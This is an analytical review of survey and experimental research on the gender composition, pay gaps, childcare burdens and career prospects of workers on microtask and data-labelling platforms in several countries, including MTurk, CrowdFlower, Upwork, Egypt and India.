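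The gender split among workers does not follow national wealth. Workers in Germany and Spain, both rich countries, were mostly men. India and the Philippines were both in the lower-income group that Posch and colleagues defined from World Bank categories, and had the highest shares of university graduates of the ten countries. Yet most workers were men in India and women in the Philippines.

Some characteristics hardly varied across the ten countries. Most workers in each were between 18 and 34, and at least 30 per cent had a bachelor's degree or higher. In every country except Venezuela, more than 35 per cent had a full-time job besides CrowdFlower. These results contradict the idea that microtasks mainly attract unemployed people without specialised skills.

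The ILO's results suggest that the gender balance depends on the platform as well as the country. In 2017, Clickworker and Prolific had about as many women as men, while men were the clear majority on CrowdFlower and Microworkers. Clickworker is a German company, and 39 per cent of its respondents lived in Germany. Germans on CrowdFlower were mostly men in the same year. CrowdFlower's interface was only in English, and a platform that recruits in the local language might reach a different part of the population, though no survey has tested this.

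### France, Brazil and Egypt

DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor), a research group in France, has run separate surveys in several countries. Its French study, from 2018 and 2019, collected over 900 questionnaires through FouleFactory, a Paris platform open only to residents of France. Tubaro and colleagues report that 56 per cent of the respondents were women. Most respondents had another occupation, including 61 per cent of the women and 68 per cent of the men. Women were more likely than men to have children at home.

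The French result is not typical of Europe. Tubaro and colleagues cite a study of four international platforms (Forde and others, 2017) in which 60 per cent of European workers were men. FouleFactory's workers are therefore a poor guide to French people on other platforms, and a worse one to European workers in general.

Surveys of Brazilian workers differ on whether men or women are the majority. Men were the majority of the Brazilians on CrowdFlower in 2016 and 2017, but DiPLab's 2023 survey of Brazil, by Matheus Viana Braz, Tubaro and Antonio Casilli, reportedly reached more women than men. Both can be right, since the gender split can differ between platforms and the workforce could plausibly have changed in the six years between the surveys. Brazilian respondents' circumstances changed quickly even between the two rounds of Posch and colleagues' study, when the share with full-time jobs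 fell from 59.5 to 46.2 per cent and the share who were unemployed rose from 13.1 to 21.6 per cent.

To survey workers in Egypt, Raymond and her co-authors posted a 133-question Arabic questionnaire on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024. Of the 639 people who completed it, 76 per cent were men, three-quarters were between 18 and 34, and 60 per cent had a bachelor of science or a technical degree. Many respondents therefore had far more technical training than they needed to describe an image or transcribe a conversation.

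Raymond and her co-authors compare the 76 per cent with the ILO's finding that nearly 70 per cent of workers on Microworkers worldwide were men, and take the difference as a sign of cultural barriers to women in Egypt. The ILO's figure for developing countries, about 80 per cent men, is a better comparison, and Egypt had a slightly higher share of women than that. Barriers to women may well exist, since *Data Work in Egypt* lists worries about online safety and weak legal protection, but the gender balance alone does not show that they are stronger in Egypt than in other developing countries.

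Once they were on a platform, Egyptian women worked nearly as many hours as men, averaging 11.5 a week against 12.7. Over the three months before the survey, women earned $49 on average and men $54. Both gaps are about 9 per cent, which suggests that hourly pay was similar. Women seem to have put more effort into finding tasks, though, since 51 per cent looked for new work more than once a day, against 38 per cent of men. If women did not count the time they spent searching as work, their real hourly return was lower than men's.

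### The ILO's $4.43 and Egyptian pay

*Data Work in Egypt* reports average earnings of $1.22 an hour and compares them with $4.43, which it describes as the ILO's average for microtasks in developing countries. But in the ILO report, Berg and colleagues calculated $4.43 as the 2017 average across all five platforms, including American and European workers, and counted only paid hours.

With unpaid time included, the average for all workers was $3.31 an hour, and half earned less than $2.16. The average was $2.22 in Asia and the Pacific and $1.33 in Africa.

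The apparent change in Egyptian pay depends on the figure used for comparison. Measured against $4.43, Egyptian pay would be almost three-quarters below the old level. But Raymond and her co-authors conclude that hourly rates "remain frozen", which fits the African average of $1.33 much better. Even that comparison is rough, because the ILO's African average covers a whole continent and includes unpaid time, while the Egyptian average may exclude it.

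The rate was ordinary by local standards, since the average Egyptian hourly wage was about $1.01, but respondents had difficulty getting enough work. They earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, about 40 per cent of Egypt's minimum wage, and their income varied widely from month to month. Collecting the money could also be a problem, and 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to receive what the platforms owed them.

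### Main income or extra income?

Ipeirotis offered an explanation for why MTurk workers were more often women in the United States and more often men in India. Most American workers used MTurk to supplement other income, and it suited stay-at-home parents and people with too little work, who are more likely to be women. In India, more workers treated MTurk as a main or significant source of income, and more men took it up. Tubaro and colleagues extend the idea to France, where they see platforms attracting second earners with care responsibilities.

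The explanation is plausible, but it began as a comparison of India and the United States, which differ in wages, education and how many women do paid work. Any of these differences could explain the contrast equally well. Ipeirotis published workers' motives by country and their gender by country, but did not show whether women within either country were the ones working for extra money.

Data from more countries provide a better test of the account, so the table compares its predictions with the surveys by Posch and colleagues, Tubaro and colleagues, and Raymond and her co-authors. "Low" means relatively few workers called the platform their main source of income.

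| Country and platform | Platform as main income | Majority the account predicts | Majority in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CrowdFlower | Low | Women | Women |
| France, FouleFactory | Low | Women | Women |
| India, CrowdFlower | High | Men | Men |
| Venezuela, CrowdFlower | High (29 per cent, then 41.5) | Men | Men |
| Philippines, CrowdFlower | High | Men | Women |
| Brazil, CrowdFlower | Low (11.1 per cent, then 15.9) | Women | Men |
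| Germany and Spain, CrowdFlower | Low | Women | Men |
| Russia, CrowdFlower | Lowest of the ten | Women | Men |
| Egypt, Microworkers and Clickworker | Depends on the question | Unclear | Men |

The prediction holds for the two countries that inspired it and for Venezuela and France, but fails for the Philippines, Brazil, Germany, Spain and Russia. Posch and colleagues also concluded that the account does not generally hold between high- and low-income countries, and they left the cause of the differences to later research. If DiPLab's Brazilian survey did reach mostly women, Brazil would fit the prediction on one platform and contradict it on another.

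Whether the account fits Egypt depends on how "main income" is defined. Platform earnings there were small, and nearly half of the workers had another job, usually full-time. On that evidence the work is a supplement, and the account wrongly predicts a majority of women. But 83 per cent gave financial necessity as their main reason for doing the work, and three-quarters needed the platforms to pay their bills. Ipeirotis's questionnaire described "primary" income as money for things such as bills and groceries. By that definition the Egyptians rely on platforms for primary income, and the account correctly predicts a majority of men.

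The ILO's survey has the same ambiguity. About 32 per cent of its respondents called platform work their main source of income, but Berg and colleagues got 56 per cent when they counted people who had no other job or earned more on platforms than in their other job. Someone whose partner earns most of the household's money may have no income except from platforms and still think of it as extra. Surveys that ask about the worker's own income will classify that person differently from surveys that ask about the household's.

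Comparisons of women and men in the same country give some support to the idea that women with few outside jobs turn to platforms more than men do. In the ILO survey, 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men had been looking after children or a disabled or elderly adult before they started platform work. In France, women were less likely than men to have another occupation. In Egypt, 21 per cent of women had no other job, against 10 per cent of men. The Egyptian figures seem too low, since only about half of all respondents had another job. They may refer to people who were neither working nor studying.

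Childcare can explain why some women choose the work, but not why so few Egyptian or German women do, because women in those countries look after children too. The wider labour market may explain the low share in Egypt, where women are less than a fifth of the labour force. The platform workforce there is 24 per cent women, so it is, if anything, more open to them than Egyptian employment in general. The labour market does not explain the pattern in Russia, where women are nearly half of the labour force but were a minority on CrowdFlower.

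Technical education and contacts may also affect who does the work. Of the ILO's respondents with degrees, 57 per cent had specialised in science and technology. Most Egyptian respondents knew somebody who worked in the technology sector, usually a friend. Most of these ties were between men, and only 7 per cent were between women. Men could therefore be more likely to hear about the platforms through contacts, although most Egyptian respondents had found them through an internet search.

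### Most surveys predate the generative AI boom

The MTurk surveys, the ten-country study, the ILO's report and the French questionnaire describe platform workers in general better than they describe data workers. They all date from 2008 to 2019, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of their respondents' work had little to do with AI. In the ILO survey, 65 per cent commonly answered questionnaires or took part in experiments, and 46 per cent visited websites to view or open content. Only 8 per cent did tasks connected with training AI systems, though others may have done so without knowing, since a transcription can end up in a training set.

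Most of these workers will have left the platforms by now. If workers had kept leaving MTurk at the rate Difallah and colleagues estimated, fewer than one in three hundred of those there in July 2017 would remain at the end of 2026. Newcomers can resemble the people they replace, as they largely did between Posch and colleagues' two rounds. Venezuela was the main exception. As its economy collapsed, the share of its workers who spent more than 40 hours a week on CrowdFlower rose from 9.6 to 19.5 per cent between the rounds.

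The Egyptian survey, with fieldwork in 2024, is closer to current conditions. Most respondents had used UHRS, Microsoft's closed system, where workers judge search results and other material to improve the company's AI. Raymond and her co-authors recruited on Clickworker, one of the firms that give people access to UHRS, so UHRS may look more dominant in the sample than it is in Egypt. They also define data work widely, including liking videos and subscribing to channels for pay, on the grounds that these clicks feed the systems that recommend content.

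The other recent samples are smaller. In a 2026 survey of a messaging channel for Kenyan data workers, about 43 per cent of respondents were women. That is twice the share the ILO found in developing countries, but the channel's members may work for labelling companies as well as platforms. None of these surveys covers the expert tier, and there is no reason to expect the same mix of women and men there.

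## Why do women earn less than men on platforms that hide gender?

Women on MTurk earn less per hour than men, even though requesters do not normally know a worker's gender, everyone gets the same amount for the same task, and nobody negotiates. Two studies of tasks done between 2015 and 2017 found gaps of roughly 10 and 20 per cent.

Requesters sometimes know a worker's gender, because some surveys ask for it and some researchers recruit only women or only men. *The persistence of pay inequality* (Litman, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) still found a pay gap after excluding tasks open to only one gender and follow-ups to earlier studies. Prejudice among requesters therefore cannot be the main explanation. Unequal treatment elsewhere could still contribute if it limits the time women have for the work or lowers the pay they will accept.

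Paying by the piece doesn't always keep men's and women's hourly earnings close, though in theory it should. *Skills, Job Application Strategies, and the Gender Wage Gap* (Teutloff, Stenzhorn and Kässi, 2025) cites the economic historian Claudia Goldin, who found that when manufacturers paid by the piece in the late nineteenth century, men and women in identical jobs earned almost the same. But American women who drive for Uber earn 4 to 7 per cent less per hour than the men, according to a study that Adams-Prassl cites, even though the company sets the rates. The men have driven for Uber longer on average, work in different areas and drive faster.

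### Choosing lower-paid tasks and taking longer

A worker's effective hourly wage depends on what a task advertises and on how long the worker takes compared with the requester's estimate:

effective hourly wage = advertised hourly pay × (stated time ÷ time taken)

A $1 survey with a listed time of 12 minutes has an advertised rate of $5 an hour. Someone who finishes it in 10 minutes earns $6 an hour, and someone who needs 15 minutes earns $4. Women can therefore earn less than men on average by choosing tasks with lower advertised rates, by taking longer to complete them, or both.

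Litman and colleagues tried to separate the two with records from CloudResearch, the recruiting firm that employs Litman. The records covered 12,312 women and 9,959 men, who completed nearly five million tasks between January 2016 and June 2017. Most of the tasks were short studies for academics and market researchers, with titles such as "Ten-minute social science study".

The average effective hourly wage was $5.70, and women earned an average of 60 cents an hour less than men. Litman and colleagues report this gap as 10.5 per cent, which is its share of the overall average. It is about 10 per cent of men's average.

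They then compared women and men whose tasks advertised the same hourly pay, and the gap fell to 46 cents. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for 14 cents of the gap, half the 28-cent difference in advertised hourly pay ($4.87 for men's tasks and $4.59 for women's). This would make sense if an extra dollar of advertised pay raised workers' actual earnings by only about 50 cents, presumably because requesters who advertise high pay tend to underestimate how long their tasks take.

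In a third comparison, Litman and colleagues also allowed for workers' race, age, marital status, number of children and experience, the type of task and how soon each worker picked it up. The gap fell to 32 cents. They attribute this remainder to women completing tasks more slowly, and say it makes up 56.6 per cent of the whole gap. But 32 is only 53 per cent of 60, and rounding could not raise that figure even to 55 per cent.

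By the formula above, two people whose tasks advertise the same hourly pay can earn different amounts only if one takes longer relative to the stated time. The whole 46-cent gap must therefore come from women taking longer than men relative to that time. The 14 cents that disappear in the third comparison are the part of that difference associated with experience, age, family and similar factors. Men were more experienced, as 43 per cent of them had completed over a thousand earlier tasks, compared with 33 per cent of women.

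Time is also the weakest measurement in the study. MTurk workers can accept several tasks at once, and the clock runs on all of them, including those left waiting. Litman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure speed directly. One passage of their methods defines "actual" pay by the task length the requester stated, which would make it the same as advertised pay, but the two must differ because average actual pay is 82 cents higher.

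Differences in the type of work do not explain why women earned less. Litman and colleagues used the words in task titles to sort tasks into clusters such as games, consumer surveys and psychology studies. Men did between 47 and 50 per cent of the tasks in every cluster, and in each one the tasks women did had lower advertised pay. The gap also appeared at every hour of the day and on every day of the week.

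### The cost of interruptions

Adams-Prassl had better records of time. Her log from the CrowdWorkers plug-in timed each task, and the workers whose gender she could infer, 936 women and 869 men, had done about 1.6 million tasks. Her study first appeared as a discussion paper in 2020, and a revised version with three co-authors came out in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025. In both, the wage of worker *i* on task *j* is

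w(i, j) = piece rate(j) ÷ (submit time(i, j) − accept time(i, j))

On average women took 2.25 minutes per task and men 1.95, and women earned about 20 per cent less per hour.

That figure counts every task equally, so a person who did 10,000 tasks counts a hundred times as much as a person who did 100. When Adams-Prassl instead divided each worker's total earnings by their total time and counted every worker once, women earned about 10 per cent less. The gap must therefore be wider among the most active workers. A few very busy men with high earnings could account for much of the difference, which is one reason the estimates have wide margins of error.

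Women earned about as much per month as men because they worked for longer. Women averaged 272 tasks and $41 a month, and men averaged 257 tasks and $38, but neither difference was statistically significant. Adams-Prassl also found no significant difference in the types of task that women and men chose or in the pay per task.

The hourly pay gap most likely arises in batches of similar tasks. A requester might post 1,000 images to classify, and when a worker submits one, MTurk immediately shows the next. Workers who keep going learn the instructions once and settle into a rhythm, while those who stop may lose that rhythm and may return to find that others have finished the batch.

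Women stopped more often, took longer breaks between tasks and were less likely to complete many tasks in one session, which Adams-Prassl defined as a run of tasks with no pause of more than ten minutes. To check whether slow workers were simply the ones who took more breaks, she compared each worker's tasks with the same worker's tasks at other times. People earned more per hour deep into a long session and less after a pause. In the 2020 version, a task that followed a break in the longest tenth paid about 64 per cent less per hour than one that followed a break in the shortest tenth. Men and women lost about equally when they interrupted their work.

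She then estimated how much of the gap these patterns explain. Among workers with similar experience, doing tasks of similar type and reward, women earned about 16 per cent less per hour. When she also allowed for breaks, session length and switches between tasks, the gap fell to about 9 per cent. (Both percentages are converted from the logarithms in her regressions.) The 2020 paper attributes 26 per cent of the gap to breaks and 22 per cent to position within a session. Its method gives each factor the same share regardless of the order in which factors are added. The results of the three-step method that Litman and colleagues used do depend on the order, so a different one could have given task choice a larger or smaller share.

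The same-worker comparison does not fully establish the cause. A worker who finds a large batch of easy tasks will stay longer and earn more per hour, and Adams-Prassl's task categories, such as "transcription" and "rating", are too broad to separate this effect from the benefit of working without a break.

Women may only have looked slow because they left a task open while they did something else. Adams-Prassl tested this with one-off tasks, many of them surveys, which left more room for a break because they took 6.7 minutes on average, compared with about two for batch tasks. If breaks caused the gap, it should have been at least as large on the one-off tasks, but she found almost none. Her follow-up survey also gave little support to the idea that women were slower because they took more care, since women and men wrote answers of similar length.

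The 9 per cent gap that remains after all these allowances is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but this does not show that women and men who work in the same pattern earn the same. If the true gap is 9 per cent, it is nearly as large as the one Litman and colleagues began with.

### Mothers and childless women

Adams-Prassl's follow-up survey links the interruptions to having children. Among the 711 respondents, women and men without children had similar break lengths and similar session lengths. Mothers completed 80 fewer tasks per session than fathers and paused 1.33 minutes longer between tasks. A quarter of women and 15 per cent of men said it was extremely important that a task be easy to do alongside caring responsibilities. Women were also about twice as likely as men to say they very commonly abandoned tasks to look after family (8.2 against 3.7 per cent). Adams-Prassl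 found a significant gap in hourly earnings only among workers with children, and the 2020 paper found the largest gap among those with a child aged five or under.

Litman and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. The gap in advertised pay was 30 cents an hour among people who had never married and 16 cents among married people. It was 26 cents among people without children and 18 cents among those with three or more. They concluded that family circumstances could not account for the gap.

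| | Litman and colleagues | Adams-Prassl |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 22,271 | 1,805, of whom 711 gave details of their family |
| Main type of task | One-off research studies | Batches of small tasks |
| Overall gap in effective hourly wage | 10.5 per cent | About 20 per cent |
| Pay compared by family situation | Advertised hourly pay | Effective hourly wage |
| Gap among workers without children | 26 cents (5 per cent) | Not distinguishable from zero |
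| Gap among workers with children | 18 to 21 cents (4 per cent) | About 29 per cent |

Much of the conflict can be explained by the different kinds of pay the two studies compared. Litman and colleagues broke down only advertised pay by family situation, and advertised pay depends on which tasks people choose but not on how quickly they work. Adams-Prassl's family comparison uses the effective hourly wage, which includes speed. Both results could be true if childless women choose slightly lower-paid tasks than childless men and mothers work much more slowly than fathers. CloudResearch's records could be used to test this, since they include the number of children and the time taken, but *The persistence of pay inequality* does not give effective wages by family situation.

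The gap in advertised pay narrows among parents because fathers, like mothers, accept lower-paid tasks, so the pattern also has less to do with childless women than it first appears. Men without children did tasks that advertised $4.94 an hour, while fathers of three or more did tasks that advertised $4.67, a drop of 27 cents. The equivalent drop for women was 19 cents. Litman and colleagues also write that women were behind in every subgroup, but in their printed averages for workers aged 60 and over, women are ahead by 13 cents.

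Adams-Prassl's claim that women and men chose similar tasks is weaker than it sounds. In her data, women's tasks paid 10.3 cents each and men's 10.9, a difference of between 5 and 6 per cent. With 1,805 workers, her margin of error was about 2 cents either way, so she could not tell such a difference from chance. Litman and colleagues could, using the much larger CloudResearch sample, and found a 5.8 per cent difference in advertised hourly pay. Her figures are per task and theirs are per hour, but the results are compatible.

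Her evidence on children is also imprecise. The pay gap between women and men without children was about 4 per cent in the 2020 version and 9 per cent in an appendix to the later one, and neither estimate differs reliably from zero. Only about 140 of the 711 men and women who responded had a child of five or under. The difference between the gender gaps for parents and for childless workers falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Her results suggest that the gap is larger among parents, but they do not rule out a modest one among people without children.

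The studies still disagree about one-off tasks. Adams-Prassl found almost no gap on them, with a margin of error from about 7 per cent in men's favour to 2 per cent in women's. Litman and colleagues found a gap of 10.5 per cent on work that consisted largely of one-off studies. Queued tasks may explain some of the difference. If women more often accept several surveys at once and leave some waiting, their recorded times will overstate how long they worked. Adams-Prassl could identify overlapping tasks, and when she excluded them, the gap she measured before allowing for work patterns fell from about 16 per cent to about 11. Litman and colleagues did not separate overlapping tasks. The plug-in's users may also differ from the people who take most research surveys.

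Adams-Prassl's results are probably the better guide to data work. More than 60 per cent of the tasks in her records were data entry, verification, rating or transcription, and labelling comes in the kind of batches where she found the gap. A one-off survey is less like labelling work such as outlining a thousand vehicles.

### Do women accept lower pay?

Interruptions and children do not explain why a woman would choose a survey that advertises $4.59 an hour over one that advertises $4.87. Litman and colleagues suggest that women have a lower reservation wage, the lowest pay a worker will accept. Years of lower pay in other jobs may have led women to expect less, even where nobody knows their gender.

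The same team, Rosen, Litman and colleagues, later tested this idea. *Pay Justice in a Newly Developing Economy* describes how they asked 11,308 microtask workers, 46 per cent of them women, for the lowest hourly wage they would accept for a hypothetical full-time job. Women gave lower figures than men. Over the following weeks, the researchers tracked what the same people earned on about six million tasks. The full study is the preprint *New job economies and old pay gaps* (2021).

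Rosen and colleagues fitted a model with three steps: gender affects pay in ordinary jobs, pay in those jobs affects how much a person expects to earn, and that expectation affects earnings on the platform. The method, called serial mediation, tests whether each link holds after allowing for the earlier ones. They conclude that women earn less on the platform "directly because of their lower pay expectations".

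Data can fit a causal chain without proving that each step causes the next. A woman who can only work from home, or who expects to stop whenever a child needs her, may say she would accept low pay because she has fewer alternatives, and the same circumstances could also slow her work. Her expectations would then predict her earnings without causing them. The question was also about a full-time job, and the lowest salary a person would accept may be a poor guide to what they will take for a ten-minute survey.

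*Women Expect Lower Pay Than Men in Anonymous Online Platforms* (Jaffe and Litman, 2021) reports that women's expectations were lower even after allowing for age, occupation, education and income. If low pay elsewhere were the only source of low expectations, comparing people with similar incomes should have removed most of the difference. Rosen and colleagues write that the earlier gap arose mainly because women chose lower-paid tasks, but in the 2020 study choice accounted for 14 of the 60 cents, or less than a quarter. Lower expectations could explain that part, but it is harder to see how they would make women work more slowly.

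Adams-Prassl's survey gives little support to the idea that women care less about pay. About 61 per cent of women and 57 per cent of men called a task's pay extremely important in deciding whether to do it. The survey does not rule out that women accept a lower minimum, since they could do so while caring just as much about pay.

Rosen and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question. It would give a random group of women information about how their choices affect their earnings, then compare their pay with that of women who did not receive it. Litman and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for research studies, in which researchers set quotas so that women fill half the places in well-paid studies. That would narrow the difference in advertised pay but would not help a worker who keeps losing her place in a batch.

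### Freelancers who set their own rates

Women's lower pay expectations are easier to observe where workers name their own price. On Upwork, a freelancing platform for longer jobs such as writing, design and programming, workers post an hourly rate on their profiles. But Upwork does not hide gender, because clients see names and often photographs. A woman there may ask for less because she undervalues her work, or because she expects clients to refuse a higher rate from a woman.

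Foong, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Women (Still) Ask For Less*, collected the profiles of 48,019 American workers in December 2017 and inferred gender from first names. The median woman asked for $26 an hour, 74 per cent of the $35 the median man asked for. Part of the difference came from the kind of work, as women outnumbered men in the four lowest-paid categories (writing, translation, administrative support and customer service) and men outnumbered women in software and engineering.

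Foong and colleagues then grouped women and men with similar education, job category, and experience on and off the platform. Within these groups, women asked for an average of $6.28 an hour, or 13.6 per cent, less than men. Some of the gap came from a few very high rates, around $150 an hour, which men posted more than twice as often as women. Without those rates, the gap was $3.46, or 8.8 per cent.

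These are asking rates, and clients may have paid less. Only about a fifth of the workers had logged any hours on hourly jobs, so most of the rates had never been paid. Among the 9,747 workers who had logged hours, the median was 49 hours for women and 33 for men. Foong and colleagues multiplied each person's hours by their current rate and found a median total of $1,387 for women and $1,278 for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. The men's mean was higher, at $15,276 against $13,382, because more of the highest earners were men. On MTurk, women also earned as much in total as men by working longer.

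In a later study, Teutloff, Stenzhorn and Kässi used data on what clients paid on a large American freelancing platform that asked not to be named. They found that women earned about 30 per cent less per hour than men. The gap narrowed to 12.6 per cent when they allowed for skills and education, and to 1.8 per cent when they also allowed for how people applied for work, including which projects they chose and what rate they asked for.

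Allowing for workers' bids nearly removes the gap, but this explains less than it seems to, because bids largely determine pay on the platform. It doesn't show why women bid lower. Teutloff and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to win the projects they applied for, and that their projects lasted longer. They suggest that some women may accept a lower rate in return for steadier work. They had no information on workers' children or partners, so they could not check whether these were the women with care responsibilities.

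A woman who asks for lower pay and gets more work may be making a sensible choice, given the options she has. But she has to work more hours for the same income, which matters most to people with little free time.

### Pay on AI-training platforms

The MTurk records date from 2015 to 2017 and the Upwork profiles from 2017. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the platforms that now recruit people to write, rate and correct answers for chatbots. The Egyptian survey of 2024 comes closest. Women's and men's hourly pay looked similar in it, but most of its respondents did lower-paid tasks.

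Newer figures for freelancing in general suggest that women still ask for less. *Canada Gender Wage Gap* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that the payments company Remitly analysed more than 58,000 Upwork freelancers worldwide and found that women's rates were 19 per cent lower than men's. The workforce data company Revelio Labs (2026) estimates that women have opened about 63 per cent of American Upwork accounts since 2022. *Gender pay gap persists in gig economy* (Learning News) reports that Revelio Labs also found that men and women complete similar amounts of work over time. If so, women may no longer make up for lower rates with longer hours, as they appeared to in 2017. Both companies analysed Upwork as a whole, not AI work specifically.

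The MTurk explanations may also fit the newer work poorly. Where a firm pays by the hour, a worker who stops to collect a child from school loses pay for that time, but her hourly rate does not fall as it would on a piece rate. A gap could still arise if women are less likely to get into the better-paid projects, such as the legal work that recruiters have advertised at $400 an hour, or less able to accept an induction call at 45 minutes' notice. The firms' records of each worker's rate, hours and offers of work would show whether this happens.

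## How do childcare and housework shape women's data work?

The MTurk records show that mothers paused more than fathers, but not what anyone did during a pause. To learn how paid tasks fit around unpaid work at home, researchers have to ask workers. Tubaro and colleagues did this in their French survey, posting 127 questions as a paid task on FouleFactory, which by their estimate had about 7,000 active workers a month. They analysed the answers of 509 women and 399 men, then interviewed about 70 of these respondents.

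### Housework and the third shift in France

Women on the platform reported an average of 150 minutes of housework and childcare a day, and men reported 79. This gap of about 70 minutes is close to the 78 minutes that other researchers found in the French population in 2010.

Most of the gap between women and men comes from parents. Tubaro and colleagues write that it was 104 minutes among parents and 12 minutes among people without children, though the averages in their table imply 23 minutes for people without children, a discrepancy they do not explain. Fathers did about 115 minutes a day however many children they had, while mothers did 212 minutes with one or two children and 279 with three or more. Women were also more likely than men to live with children under 18 (46 against 30 per cent), which widens the overall gap. If the women's share had also been 30 per cent, the gap would have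 been closer to 50 minutes than 70.

Women and men spent about the same time on platform tasks each week, whether or not they had children, but women tended to work on more days. Of the women, 56 per cent logged in every day, compared with 44 per cent of men, who more often worked once or a few times a week. Tubaro and colleagues conclude that women worked in shorter, more frequent sessions. They did not time the sessions, but the conclusion follows if weekly hours were equal and women worked on more days.

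Having children also affected when people did tasks. Among parents, 71 per cent of women and 57 per cent of men did tasks during office hours. The most popular time overall was six to ten in the evening, but only 42 per cent of mothers did tasks then, compared with 57 per cent of women without children. In the interviews, men often described doing tasks in long stretches, for instance from the end of their job until dinner. Women more often described switching between tasks and either their main job or the housework.

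In 1989 Arlie Hochschild and Anne Machung called the housework and childcare that employed mothers do after work the "second shift". When these women also do platform work, Tubaro and colleagues call it a third shift. One of their interviewees, A., is a 50-year-old engineer raising three children alone. She earns €80 to €100 a month on several platforms and is always "watching out for tasks to do". She has no fixed hours for this work and does much of it in her leisure time, often after dinner while watching television. She sometimes works in her lunch break too, and occasionally during her employer's time.

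Working in short gaps gives someone like A. a steady supply of tasks but little time to search for better-paid ones or ask other workers for advice. Tubaro and colleagues speculate that this could lower women's pay, but they did not compare women's and men's hourly earnings. Any such loss would add to the cost of interruptions that Adams-Prassl found on MTurk.

The term does not fit everyone on the platform. About 39 per cent of the women had no other job, so for them the tasks were at most a second shift. Some employed fathers also work three shifts. Of the women with another job, 32 per cent worked part-time, compared with 11 per cent of the men, and the figures for French workers in general are similar.

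### Does the work lead to a technology career?

Low-paid tasks might still be worth doing if they led to a better job, perhaps at one of the technology companies that many of the tasks serve. Tubaro and colleagues examined whether women were as well placed as men to make that move. They first compared education and skills, and found little difference. About 39 per cent of the women and 47 per cent of the men had at least a bachelor's degree, but overall levels of education did not differ significantly. Women and men also gave similar ratings of their own skills with search engines, spreadsheets and other basic software.

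They then used a position generator to measure whom the workers knew. Respondents saw a list of 48 occupations and said whether they knew anybody in each. They could name one person per occupation and give that person's gender. Eight of the occupations were in technology, including software developer, data scientist and computer technician. On average, women knew somebody in 14.8 occupations and men in 16.1, which is not a significant difference. But in the eight technology occupations, women had 1.72 contacts and men 2.65.

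To find out how far people's contacts were of their own gender, Tubaro and colleagues used an index:

index = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

The index is the number of contacts of the respondents' own gender minus the number of the other gender, divided by the total. It is +1 if all contacts share the respondents' gender, −1 if none do, and 0 if they divide equally. The women named 196 women and 542 men in technology, so their index was (196 − 542) ÷ 738, or −0.47. The men named 704 men and 138 women, which gives +0.67. Across all 48 occupations, the index was −0.08 for women and +0.33 for men.

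Most of the difference in technology arises because few women work there. They made up 23 per cent of the French digital workforce in 2017. If everyone's contacts had matched that share, the index would have been −0.54 for women and +0.54 for men. Women knew slightly more women in technology than expected from their share of the workforce, and men knew noticeably fewer. Even so, the 509 women named only 196 women in technology between them, so at least three-fifths named none. This could matter because people tend to get advice and job leads from others like themselves, including others of the same gender.

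Contacts may themselves depend on what people studied. In the study, 34 per cent of the men had studied engineering, compared with 7 per cent of the women, and engineers tend to know other engineers. Tubaro and colleagues do not compare women and men who studied the same subject, so they cannot tell whether contacts matter separately from training.

They also did not follow anyone over time. They found that women have fewer contacts and inferred that women have worse career prospects, but they did not observe whether contacts help platform workers get technology jobs or whether employers value platform experience. The survey covered only current workers, so it would have missed any women who had used FouleFactory to get into the industry before 2018 and moved on.

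*Ghost Work* (2019), by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, reports cases of Indian women who took up platform tasks to keep their technical knowledge current and fill gaps in their CVs, hoping to return to employment later. These cases show why some women value the work, but not how many of them get the jobs they hope for.

### Permission and secrecy in India

For some women in India, the main difficulty is getting permission to work at all. In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, Munir, Mah and colleagues write that women in South Asia may label data in secret, on cheap devices, to get around patriarchal norms at home. They cite *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues, 2022), a study of low-income Indian women on one platform.

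The women in that study had to seek their families' permission, often without encouragement, and many worked in poor conditions and had to hide what they were doing. The work harmed their physical and emotional wellbeing. It also gave them more confidence and control over their lives, a finding that Munir and colleagues leave out when they cite the study. Varanasi and colleagues' study is qualitative, so it cannot show how common secrecy is in India, and it does not cover the rest of South Asia.

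### Two experiments with home-based jobs

Two large experiments in India measured the effect of offering women data work at home. The researchers assigned the offers at random, so the results do not depend on which women seek out a platform.

The first took place in West Bengal, where Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024), in *Bringing Work Home*, recruited women who were neither working nor in training from 1,670 households. Nearly all were married, 69 per cent had never done paid work, and only 36 per cent said they had the final say on whether they worked. Some were offered a month's part-time work with Karya, an Indian platform for smartphone tasks, helping to build speech datasets for language models.

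Fifteen per cent of the women accepted the job when it was in an office, 29 per cent when they could do it at home, and between 46 and 48 per cent when they could also look after children while they worked. Being able to choose their own hours, which advocates of platform work often praise, made no significant difference.

Ho and colleagues found in an experiment that working at home made women slower and less accurate. They waited until women had accepted a job, then surprised a random half of those with a less flexible one by upgrading them to the most flexible. This avoided comparing women who chose home jobs with women who chose office jobs, who might be different kinds of worker. Women who would have gone to the office but worked at home instead were 20 per cent slower and 4 per cent less accurate, and their unbroken sessions were 25 per cent shorter. This is stronger evidence than the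 MTurk logs that working at home breaks up the work and slows it down, because chance decided who worked where. The women were on piece rates, so they bore the loss themselves.

The second experiment, in Mumbai, tested whether a better office would close the gap. In *What prevents Indian housewives from local flexible work opportunities?*, Jalota describes how she and Lisa Ho recruited 3,200 married women who were not in paid work and offered data-labelling jobs to all except a control group. They opened 35 women-only offices within five minutes' walk of the women's homes, with female supervisors and room for children. The tasks, mainly reading sentences aloud to train AI models, were the same at home and in the office, and the app ran only during office hours.

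Of the women offered the job at home, 56 per cent took it, compared with 27 per cent of those offered it in an office. Women with caring duties were as likely as others to accept the office job. In a follow-up experiment, the gap was 23 percentage points. About 8 points came from being unable to combine the office job with housework, and 12 came from restrictions on women's movement and from neighbours being able to see that they worked. To separate these causes, the researchers offered some women a home job that required a two-minute daily visit to the office. Fewer women accepted it, mainly because those from less progressive households turned it down.

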